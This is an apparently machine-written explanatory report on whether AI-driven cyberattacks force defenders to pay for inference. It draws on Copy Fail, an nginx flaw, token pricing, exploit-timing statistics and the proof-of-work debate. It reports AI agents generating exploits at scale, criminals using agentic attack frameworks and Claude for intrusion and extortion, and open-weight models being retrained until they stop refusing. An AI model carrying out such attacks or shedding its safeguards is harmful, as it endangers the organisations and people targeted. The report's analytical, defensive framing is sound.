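# Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks force defenders to buy AI, and what that means for the companies that sell it

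## How AI is used in cyberattack and defence, and how it is paid for

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. Defenders and attackers now both use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for some of their work. These models can find mistakes in program code, write software that exploits those mistakes, and sort through the records an intruder leaves behind. Running a trained model, called inference, takes computing power that someone has to pay for each time. Many users pay an inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them, whether or not it made them.

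Some security researchers argue that once attackers use language models, defenders must use them too, and that security then depends on paying for inference. Judging that claim requires some idea of where in an attack a model makes a difference.

### One flaw from beginning to end

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the working code or method that uses it. The vulnerability nicknamed Copy Fail dates from 2017, when developers introduced a logic error while trying to speed up a cryptographic routine in Linux, the open-source operating system on many of the world's servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*, the error let anyone with an ordinary user account overwrite four bytes in the machine's working copy of a file. That is enough to become root, the user with full control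 of the machine.

Copy Fail had been in Linux for nine years when Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with the company's AI tool for analysing source code. Theori (2026) says the search took one hour, in a press release that also advertises the tool. Lee told the Linux security team on 23 March 2026, and the fix entered the main Linux source code on 1 April. Theori announced the flaw on 29 April. By the next day, a working exploit was on the code-sharing site GitHub, and UCLA (2026) had relayed reports of attacks in a security notice. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use (Borecraft, 2026), though Microsoft was then seeing mostly preliminary testing.

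A fix in the source code does not by itself protect a server that is already running. The organisations that package Linux for users, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, first had to build the fix into an update, and then every administrator had to install it. So a flaw passes through five stages: someone introduces it, someone finds it, someone exploits it, the maker patches it, and the user installs the patch. The exploit can come before or after the maker's patch.

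The gap between the last two stages matters more than it used to. The Copy Fail fix had been in public source code for four weeks before the announcement, and an attentive reader can tell from a patch where the flaw was. Google says that an AI framework turned security patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). An attacker may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a certain flaw concerned and found that agents could work out the exploit from that.

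A second case shows that a flaw can remain a problem after a patch is issued. The web server program nginx, which handles traffic for about 225 million websites, had a critical flaw in code from 2015. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (Ohfeld and Schwartz, 2026) reports that five teams found it independently. An attacker could plausibly have found it too. F5, the company behind nginx, issued an emergency patch on 18 November 2026. Within four hours of the disclosure, the security firm BI.ZONE had logged more than 30 attempts to exploit this and related flaws, according to *Каждый третий сервер nginx в России под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026). The next day, *Critical remote code execution flaws found in Nginx web server* (Jones, 2026) reported F5's statement that it had no evidence of exploitation. The two reports are compatible, because the flaws are hard to exploit and the logged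 attempts may all have failed. Censys' *Nginx2root Exposure Tracker* lists fixes for only two release branches. Administrators on older branches have to move to a newer one or switch off the feature that contains the bug, unless their Linux distributor has supplied its own fix.

### Four tasks of defence

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) see three uses for AI in defence. The Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists them as hardening, detection and investigation, and mitigation and response. This report treats installing patches as a fourth task, because a software maker can finish a patch weeks before users finish installing it.

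Hardening means finding and removing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. It is the task closest to what Theori's tool did, and the British government has tried it with AI on its own public code. In the trial that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes, one team passed each code repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before, and a person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had models combine the results into possible attack paths. Nine organisations produced 407 findings in a month for £13,000 of model use, or about £32 per finding. One finding was that a stranger could run code on a government service's build system by posting a specially worded comment. The £32 understates the cost of each new finding, because it excludes the staff who checked the results and the total includes some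 weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses.

A model can help work out which machines run the affected version of a program and whether a patch will break anything. AI can also help protect machines before they are patched. OpenAI and Cisco have released an open-source tool that uses AI to write small shields inside Linux, which block an exploit while the service keeps running, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026). Much of the delay in patching has little to do with code, though, because somebody has to know that the machine exists, find an hour when it can stop, and take responsibility if the update goes wrong.

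A security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems, detects and investigates intrusions. Older machine-learning software already flags unusual behaviour without a language model. Language models can also read alerts and logs, which lets them sort alerts, summarise evidence, or trace an intruder from one machine to another.

Responding means cutting off a machine, disabling an account or blocking an address while the intruder is still active. British plans for this go further than current practice. The NCSC wants "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches in real time, alongside "red" agents that look for weaknesses, Futurescot reports. The same plan includes automatic blocking of malicious domains, but system owners would have to authorise the agents' changes, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. This caution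 makes sense because an agent that wrongly disconnected a hospital's server could cause the same disruption as an attack.

### Tokens and bills

Providers bill for the use of a model in tokens, units of text of roughly three-quarters of a word. They charge one rate for input (what the model reads), a higher rate for output (what it writes), and a much lower rate for cached input (text kept from an earlier request). The rates below are in US dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page and an OpenAI price list.

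| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

A chat costs little at these rates, but an agent can cost much more. An agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools, which acts in many steps without a person directing each one. The model has no memory between steps, so the software sends it the whole history every time: the instructions, each file or log it has opened, and each of its own replies. Suppose an investigation starts with 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000. At the fiftieth step the history is 108,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.95 million tokens of input in total, because the starting text has been sent 50 times, the first addition 49 times, and so on. For a starting text of *c* tokens, with *a* more at each step, the total input over *n* steps is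 *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. In a long run, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

Caching softens this a good deal. At Fable's rates the 2.95 million tokens would cost about $23.60 at the full input price, and about $1.40 if the provider had cached everything the model had read before. (Output, and the surcharge for storing text, come on top.)

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as agents on 500 real programming problems. The average task used 4.17 million tokens and cost $1.86, while a chat about code used 3,390 tokens and cost about two cents. The agent tasks therefore used about 1,200 times as many tokens and cost about 80 times as much. The models date mostly from 2025 and the tasks were not security tasks, so the ratios are more useful than the prices. For anyone budgeting for agents, it also matters that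 token use on the same problem could vary by up to 30 times between runs, and that the more expensive runs were not reliably more successful.

Sorting one security alert takes about 1,000 tokens, an investigation led by a person takes 20,000 to 50,000, and a full investigation by an agent can take millions, according to rough figures in SecurityWeek's *The AI Token Costs That Can Break Cybersecurity*, by Danelle Au, a marketing executive at a security company. On those figures, and counting only input tokens, GPT-6 Sol could sort 10,000 alerts for about $20. Having an agent investigate all 10,000, at two million tokens each, would cost between $4,000 and $40,000, depending on how much of the text was cached. Few organisations would do that every day, so someone has to decide which alerts an agent should investigate.

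Faster processing also costs more. Fable's fast mode costs double the standard rate, while Anthropic's rate card for its earlier 5.1 models lists half-price batch jobs for work that isn't urgent. A defender can scan old code overnight at the batch rate, but can rarely wait when an intruder is in the network.

### Three ways to get inference

The first way is to buy from a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, either directly or through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The buyer gets the strongest models on the lab's terms, which include safeguards that refuse, filter or restrict dangerous uses. These safeguards can hinder defenders, because a request to test one's own network looks much like a request to attack someone else's. When Anthropic's safeguards flag security questions, the company sends many of them to weaker models, and security teams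 have to apply for fuller access. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default, which may concern organisations with confidential logs.

A defender can also use a company that hosts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without asking or paying the maker. The defender still pays the host by use, but several hosts can offer the same model, so the defender can switch hosts.

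A defender can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. It then pays for hardware, electricity and staff instead of tokens, and no inference provider earns anything. Au considers this the only arrangement that makes economic sense for agents that must run continuously and at full depth. That is too strong as a general rule, because a machine that sits idle most of the day is expensive too.

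### The argument, premise by premise

With these pieces in place, the case for a forced purchase of AI comes down to five premises.

1. Models give attackers speed, volume and low cost.
2. Defence at human speed cannot keep up.
3. Defenders therefore need models too.
4. Defenders have to buy the models that are effective enough, and pay as they use them.
5. Sellers of inference therefore gain.

In a 30-hour OpenAI test, an AI pipeline reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits that, like Copy Fail, raise a user's privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). That is about one exploit every two minutes, at about $1,270 each. Outside the laboratory, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026)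 found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws.

The second premise rests on a difference between attack and defence. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), finding a flaw, writing an exploit and deceiving an employee can readily be done in fewer steps and less time, while checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining software are harder to shorten. The third premise follows closely from the second and had already appeared in a 2025 NCSC forecast: as skilled attackers automate, defenders will find it harder to identify, track and stop them without effective AI of their own.

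Premise 4 has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, defenders must buy some inference, much as they buy antivirus software. In the stronger version, their security depends on how much they spend relative to attackers.

People who expect defenders to come out ahead eventually deny that the advantage described in premise 1 will last. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first but lean towards defenders in the long run. They reason that defenders can see all of their own systems, which attackers cannot easily match. If this is right, defenders still need AI models, but the race slows as they remove the flaws that attackers exploit.

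People who put ordinary security work first reject premise 2, because an installed patch, or a network that confines an intruder to one part of it, works without having to react. Even when considering frontier AI, NCSC New Zealand holds that "the best line of defence remains effective security controls". If that is right, premise 3 loses most of its support, and AI is a useful extra.

Open-weight models put premise 4 in doubt, because a defender who can run a good enough model on its own hardware does not need to buy inference. Premise 5 could fail even if the other four hold, because a provider that sells more inference also has to pay for more computing, may have to cut its prices to keep customers, and may be selling to some of the attackers.

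## Why attackers' use of AI may force defenders to automate

Skilled attackers have always been scarce, and much security practice depends on that. An organisation could leave a minor weakness unfixed for a year because no skilled attacker was likely to look for it. People who consider defensive AI necessary think this protection is disappearing.

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published in October 2025, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that an AI agent can be useful to a criminal without being a better hacker than a person, as long as it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They expect agents eventually to excel in all four. Most of their evidence came from a single summer. The AI company XBOW topped the US rankings on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months.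 Seven teams in a US government competition found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. A criminal used Anthropic's Claude to break into networks, pick out the data worth stealing and work out how much money to demand.

If they are right, defenders can no longer rely, as they long have, on having time to patch a flaw after it becomes known or on protecting users by keeping its details secret.

### Cheap attempts and cheap checks

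The falling cost of attacks may matter more than their speed, which gets most of the attention. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants money and knows the technology but is short of labour. Until recently, such an attacker could either spend weeks on one valuable target or launch the same attack on thousands. Agents let the attacker tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets, and it doesn't matter much if most attempts fail.

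An attack that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* is profitable on average only if a success earns the attacker more than *c*/*p*. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person's tailored attack costs $5,000 and works one time in ten. It is then profitable only against victims that would yield more than $50,000. If an AI agent's attempt costs $5 and works one time in a hundred, the threshold falls to $500, even though the agent succeeds a tenth as often. On this argument, small firms and obscure software that were once unprofitable to attack become worthwhile targets.

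Some real prices are in this range. In *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, Gerlach (2026) reports that two researchers used agents to find more than 100 exploitable flaws in Windows drivers from companies such as Intel and Nvidia, at about $4 each. Gerlach also reports that another researcher produced more than 40 working exploits for a single flaw for $50. These prices presumably exclude the researchers' time, and Gerlach's company sells a security testing tool.

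The same model may help attackers more than defenders because attackers can check their results faster. Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig makes this point on Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*: "Offense has the cheapest verifier." An attacker's agent can usually tell very quickly whether an attempt has worked, and try something else if it hasn't. Zhuo and colleagues point out that attacking is also a task well suited to training, because an exploit either succeeds or fails. A defender's agent that writes a patch has to show that the patch closes the hole and that everything else still works, which can take days of testing. Defenders are at less of a disadvantage in finding flaws, because they can run the attacker's quick check on a copy of the system.

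Zhuo and colleagues doubt that providers' safeguards can contain attackers' use of AI, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing. They want defenders to build their own attacking agents, measure them on every stage of an attack, and keep them inside audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The agents' discoveries would become patches, tests and training material for purely defensive agents, which developers could then release. The paper, published in February 2026, rated most existing agents as able to find only non-critical flaws, but Theori's tool found Copy Fail the following month.

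### The attacks of autumn 2026

Zhuo and colleagues also considered the objection that criminals would avoid agents because agents are unreliable. They replied that phishing kits, ready-made packages for stealing passwords, were unreliable at first too and still made money. Later events have supported this reply. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that runs a model as an attacking agent. The attackers ran these frameworks using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access.

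The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But they gave attackers no new abilities and exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their noisy activity also makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

Developers originally built this software for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. This history complicates the proposal to teach agents to hack. Zhuo and colleagues would confine such agents to closed ranges, but the tools criminals now use also began as defensive ones that nobody confined.

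The evidence that AI was involved is stronger in some of these cases than in others. The NCSC attributes the incidents it describes to attackers using agentic frameworks. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these frameworks. The evidence linking Artex to the October breach of the European Commission is weaker, since Martin says only that the tool was "reportedly" behind it. Martin also doesn't quantify the "marked rise", so it is hard to say what share of all attacks these cases make up.

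Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's annual review described a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be true if the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, and have barely touched the newly discovered flaws. The review also calls it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028, though this is a forecast rather than an observed case.

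### From disclosure to exploitation

The most cited statistic on attackers' speed is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's article for the think tank CSIS, puts it at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026. These figures closely match those of Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation and hosts a call to action for security professionals to sign.

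Zero Day Clock measures the time from the day the US National Vulnerability Database publishes a flaw under its CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability, to the first confirmed exploitation. It includes only CVEs with confirmed exploitation, which are about 3,500 of the roughly 235,000 since 2018, or 1.5 per cent. It therefore shows how quickly attackers exploit those flaws, but not how likely they are to exploit any particular flaw.

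The Clock's headline figure is a trimmed mean, which averages each year's values after dropping the highest and lowest five per cent. According to Gerlach, it fell from 2.3 years for flaws from 2018 to 10 months for 2021 and 53 days for 2024. By August 2026, the figure for that year's flaws was minus 23 hours, so on average exploitation came before publication. The median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026).

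One good reason to distrust the size of this fall is that the data for recent years are incomplete. If attackers always exploited half of their chosen flaws on the first day and the other half exactly two years later, the flaws of 2018 would average one year, but those of 2026 would average zero because nobody could yet have seen the slower half. The Clock's own page warns that this effect pulls recent values down. It can even turn a positive average negative, because the missing late exploits are all positive numbers, and enough of them would bring the average back above zero. Gerlach accepts the warning but argues that the effect can't do this.

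The early years have the opposite problem. Few organisations kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, and CISA's list dates only from November 2021. If attackers used a flaw within a week in 2018 but nobody recorded it until the lists existed, the data would show a gap of years. The Clock partly compensates by using the dates on which working exploit code became public, which supply 19 per cent of its timestamps, but the publication of code does not show that an attack took place.

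The Clock also counts from the date of the CVE entry, which can come after the software maker's own announcement. If a maker announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday, and the CVE entry appears on Friday, the Clock records minus two days, although the maker had warned its users before the attack. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) reports that the Clock counted 320 zero-days (flaws exploited before or on the day of disclosure) for 2024, against 89 in VulnDB, a rival commercial database that the post's author works on. The author thinks the chart shows skewed data more than anything else, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

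Other measurements also show a short gap, but they differ on its length. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* reports figures from Flashpoint, the security company that owns VulnDB. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes Charrier and Weiner's study of 138 exploited flaws from 2023. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

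| Average time to exploit | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | 1.3 years | 4.2 months | 21.5 days |
| Flashpoint | 745 days | – | 44 days |
| Charrier and Weiner | – | 5 days | – |
| Mandiant | – | – | −7 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from which flaws each group counts. The security firm VulnCheck supplies most of the Clock's dates. Yet it found that attackers had exploited only about 30 per cent of its 2025 cases on or before the day the CVE appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The Clock's median of zero implies that the share was at least half. The figures probably differ because VulnCheck counted every flaw whose first evidence of exploitation came in 2025, including flaws that were already years old. The Clock counts flaws that became public in 2025, and those can't yet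 have a long delay.

AI can't explain most of the fall either. The Clock's average was already down to 8.6 months for 2022 flaws, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Some exploitation was fast long before that. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also reviews work by Householder and colleagues, who looked at 3,164 flaws with public exploit code and found a median delay of two days before the code appeared and a mean of 91 days. *Certifying Ghosts* treats the collapse as real but says the dataset does not prove AI caused it.

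A defender can do without the exact figure, because what matters is whether exploitation comes before the patch. Gerlach puts the median time for an organisation to test and install a fix at about 20 days. He also cites Google's finding that, among flaws exploited after disclosure, attackers used 12 per cent within a day of the patch, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. A typical organisation is therefore too late for somewhere between 29 and 56 per cent of these flaws, whatever one thinks of the Clock. (Too late means only that attacks have begun somewhere, and most organisations won't be among the first victims.)

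### Where human pace fails

Hardening has changed the most visibly of the four tasks of defence. Many organisations pay outside testers to attack their systems from time to time, which leaves long gaps between tests. An AI agent can search continuously, and the NCSC warns that it can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Gerlach argues that the danger is greatest in software that organisations write for themselves, because no supplier will send them patches for it. His example is the British telecoms company TalkTalk. In 2015, attackers took the personal details of 156,959 customers through three web pages that the company didn't know it was still running. Nobody had noticed their two earlier attempts that year. The regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000. TalkTalk is an odd example for an argument about AI, though, because the attackers used a free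 conventional tool, and the company could have found the flaw with the same one. The case for using AI to harden software depends on the flaws that such tools miss.

An administrator who once read each notice of a software flaw and ranked it by severity can't do that for hundreds at a time. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, and large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. Surnow cites Anthropic's report that companies using Claude Mythos, a model it had released only to selected organisations, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month. Software makers are also struggling to keep up. Two of the Clock's signatories, Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft, say they reported 15 critical flaws to eight companies and that only one got a patch.

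Criminal groups often specialise, so that one breaks into a network and another takes over to steal data or demand a ransom. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Google Cloud, 2026). An analyst used to have hours to deal with a minor infection before a more dangerous group arrived, but 22 seconds is too short for a person to respond. Google Cloud attributes the change to closer partnerships between the groups and doesn't cite AI as a cause, but the case for faster detection is the same whatever is speeding up the attacks.

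Defenders have the least time to spare when responding to an attack, because they can only begin once someone has detected the intruder. Yet response is also where defensive AI is least ready. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The British government has still allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, its planned network of defensive agents.

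Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine how the four tasks might merge. AI would first make individual researchers more productive, then become a routine service that any company could use to find flaws. Later, software makers would have agents find and repair flaws before release. In the last phase, which they call the self-healing network, organisations would patch the products they had bought without waiting for the maker. That would raise the question of who is liable when a patch they wrote themselves breaks something. Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe this as speculation, and it is better read as a list of what defenders would need than as a prediction.

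### Does it follow that defenders must use AI?

In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) observe that adversaries already use AI to move faster, and write that "Defenders must do the same." The agencies expect the change within months.

The rest of the statement is more cautious. It lists five practical actions, none of which requires AI: reduce the attack surface, speed up patching, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can access what, and prepare for incidents. The passage on AI comes afterwards and warns that success won't come from having the most tools.

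This step in the argument also assumes that the defence has to react to the attack, which often isn't true. If a company disconnects an old server from the internet, a remote attacker can't reach it, no matter how fast they work. A login that requires a physical security key is no easier to pass with a stolen password when an agent tries it ten thousand times. Speed, volume and low cost help the attacker only if each attempt has some chance of succeeding. In the earlier formula, a measure that reduces *p* to zero makes the attack unprofitable, however little the attack costs.

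In practice *p* rarely reaches zero, because barriers are often software and have flaws too. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that spies target the devices that guard the edge of a network, such as routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. Defenders also can't disconnect servers they don't know exist, which was a problem at TalkTalk.

If attackers use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it, there is usually no patch to install, so patching faster doesn't help. *Certifying Ghosts* makes a similar point about scheduled updates, which can't pre-empt an attack that has already happened. Advocates of automation cite the negative averages in the exploitation figures as proof that defenders must patch at machine speed, but those averages partly reflect attacks that faster patching usually couldn't have stopped. Quick patching helps against flaws that attackers pick up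 in the days and weeks after disclosure. For the others, a defender has to find the flaw first or limit the damage afterwards.

Automation also doesn't always require AI. Phones and browsers have installed their own updates for years without a language model, and a simple rule can cut a machine off from the network in well under 22 seconds. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that attackers will outpace defenders who still work at human speed or make too little use of AI. These are separate problems, and an organisation could fix much of the first with conventional automation.

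Even the people who signed Zero Day Clock's call to action disagree about the remedy. Nimitt Jhaveri, who runs the security company BitScore Cybertech, calls agent-based defence "the only way" to detect and respond to AI attacks. Tony Fergusson of the security company Zscaler concludes from the same chart that "at machine speed, you can't outpace the attacker". He instead recommends removing the attack surface and setting traps in what is left.

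The argument for AI is strongest where a system has to stay open and the signs of an attack are ambiguous. A hospital, for example, can't disconnect the website where patients see their records. If an intruder gets in through an unknown flaw in that site, the only traces may be an unfamiliar file and a login at a strange hour. A rule that blocked all such activity would also block doctors working nights. Someone has to judge the evidence, and a hospital with two security analysts will often be too late if the intruder needs only minutes. An AI agent could read all the evidence in time, but it would help only if the hospital trusted it to act or had someone awake to approve what it proposed.

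## Why security may become a contest of spending on inference

If defenders need AI, how much they need may depend on how much attackers buy. A defender who spends $10,000 might be safe from an attacker who spends $5,000 but not from one who spends $50,000. Security would then be a spending contest, where the outcome depends on how much each side spends relative to the other.

Drew Breunig's April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that security is a contest of spending on inference. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and that its results were still improving at that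 limit.

Breunig prices each attempt at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. Since three succeeded, that works out to about $41,700 per complete takeover. The price matters less to his argument than the fact that the model kept making progress as it used more tokens. If a model keeps finding ways in for as long as someone pays for tokens, he argues, a defender has to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will, and fix the ones it finds.

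The title refers to the way cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin work. Computers compete to find a number that gives a result below a set threshold when they put it through a fixed scrambling calculation, called a hash. Nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another, so a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total computing power. (Proof of work began as a proposal for making spam expensive to send.)

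Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had reached a similar view in January. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he describes giving agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents built more than 40 different exploits for it. The hardest one took GPT-5.2 about three hours, 50 million tokens and $50. Heelan expects that the number of tokens a hacking group can process will soon limit it more than the number of hackers it employs.

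Heelan sets two conditions for turning tokens into results. The agent must be able to search without human help and to check its own answers quickly and accurately. Writing exploits meets both, because the attacker can work on a private copy of the software. Moving through a victim's network is different, because one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. This weakens Breunig's argument, which relies on a test of moving through a network that had no defenders. Heelan's experiment is closer to the evidence Breunig's conclusion needs, although QuickJS is far simpler than the equivalent software in a web browser.

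### What an attempt costs

Breunig's price is too high. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, traces it to Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million tokens, but most of the tokens an agent uses are input, which cost $25 per million. Pensar's *You Will Be Outspent on Tokens* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing, assumes that 80 to 90 per cent of the tokens are input and estimates a cost of $3,500 to $5,000 per attempt.

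Even that leaves out the discount for cached input. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or 85 cents per million tokens. Opus's full input price was $5 per million, so nearly all of the input must have been cached. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times Opus's, which suggests about $425 for a Mythos run.

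| Pricing method | Per attempt | Per success, at 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at the output rate (Breunig) | $12,500 | $41,700 |
| Mostly input, no caching (Pensar) | $3,500–5,000 | $12,000–17,000 |
| AISI's cost for Opus, times five (after Crosley) | about $425 | about $1,400 |

The last row is a rough estimate because Opus never completed the simulated attack and Crosley found no published price for a completed run. Still, the true figure is probably much closer to $1,400 than to $41,700.

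### Why the value of an exploit might set the bill

Breunig argues that inference is getting cheaper for attackers and defenders alike, and that the market value of an exploit determines how much a defender has to pay.

Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 to an attacker, who will spend up to that much to find it. That budget covers eight attempts at $12,500 each, or 235 at $425 each. At the lower price, a defender who wants to search harder than the attacker has to pay for more than 235 attempts, which still costs about $100,000. Cheaper tokens therefore lead both sides to search more, but the defender's bill stays the same.

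This would change how companies write software. Breunig expects a third stage after development and review, in which agents look for exploits until the budget runs out. Unlike development, which is limited by human attention, this stage is limited only by money. He also expects open-source code to become more attractive, since many companies can pay to secure it.

The weak point in Breunig's argument is its reliance on a market price for exploits. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate what an exploit costs to produce from what a buyer will pay for it. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone that Apple didn't know about, and up to $3 million for ways into the Chrome browser. Those prices were for exclusive, reliable tools and were high partly because such tools were scarce.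 If models make exploits plentiful, the price should fall, and Breunig's fixed point will move.

Substitutes also hold down the price of exploits. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has no reason to pay for an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 study of breaches, in which attackers got in by abusing credentials in 22 per cent of cases and by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20 per cent.

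An exploit's value also depends on how many victims share the flaw. A flaw in the iPhone exposes hundreds of millions of phones, so Apple faces attackers with very large budgets. A flaw in a small company's custom website is worth only what an attacker can steal from that company.

Finally, an attacker would pay the full value of an exploit only if success were certain. If the defender's earlier work has cut the chance of success to one in twenty, it makes sense for the attacker to spend at most $5,000 pursuing an exploit worth $100,000. A defender who starts early therefore reduces how much the attacker is willing to spend, and doesn't need to match the exploit's full value.

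### When more tokens find nothing

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, rejects the comparison with proof of work altogether. He argues that a search for a suitable hash is certain to succeed if it runs long enough, so the side with more computing power eventually wins, whereas a search for bugs may never succeed. Each run of a model takes a slightly different path through the code, but the code has a limited number of meaningfully different states, and the model can generate only a limited number of ideas about them. After enough runs, new ones only repeat earlier attempts. The model's intelligence then limits what it can find, however many more times it runs.

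His example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found it after 27 years. The flaw was in the code for SACK, a feature of internet connections that lets a receiving computer tell the sender which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* explains that the flaw combined two mistakes:

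- OpenBSD didn't check that the start of a stretch lay within the range of data in transit. This looked harmless, because the code did check that the start came before the end.
- OpenBSD compared positions using signed 32-bit numbers, which give the wrong answer when two positions are about two billion apart.

An attacker could choose a start far outside the range and make it satisfy two contradictory conditions. The program then entered a branch that should have been unreachable, tried to write to an invalid memory address, and crashed the machine.

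To find this flaw, a model has to work out how the missing check, the faulty comparison and the impossible branch fit together. Sanfilippo argues that a weaker model will never find it, even with unlimited tokens. He tried GPT-OSS 120B, a cheap open-weight model. Such weak models sometimes report one of the two mistakes, he says, but only because the code resembles other code with bugs, and they can't explain why the two together are dangerous. Somewhat stronger models are less likely to report anything, because they don't hallucinate a bug but still can't work out the real one.

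The disagreement between Sanfilippo and Breunig turns on *p*, the chance that one run of a given model finds a given flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, 100 runs find the flaw 63 per cent of the time and 500 runs find it 99 per cent of the time, so spending decides the outcome, as Breunig says. If *p* is zero, no amount of spending will find it, as Sanfilippo says. Experiments can't easily distinguish a very small *p* from zero, because even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a *p* of almost 3 per cent.

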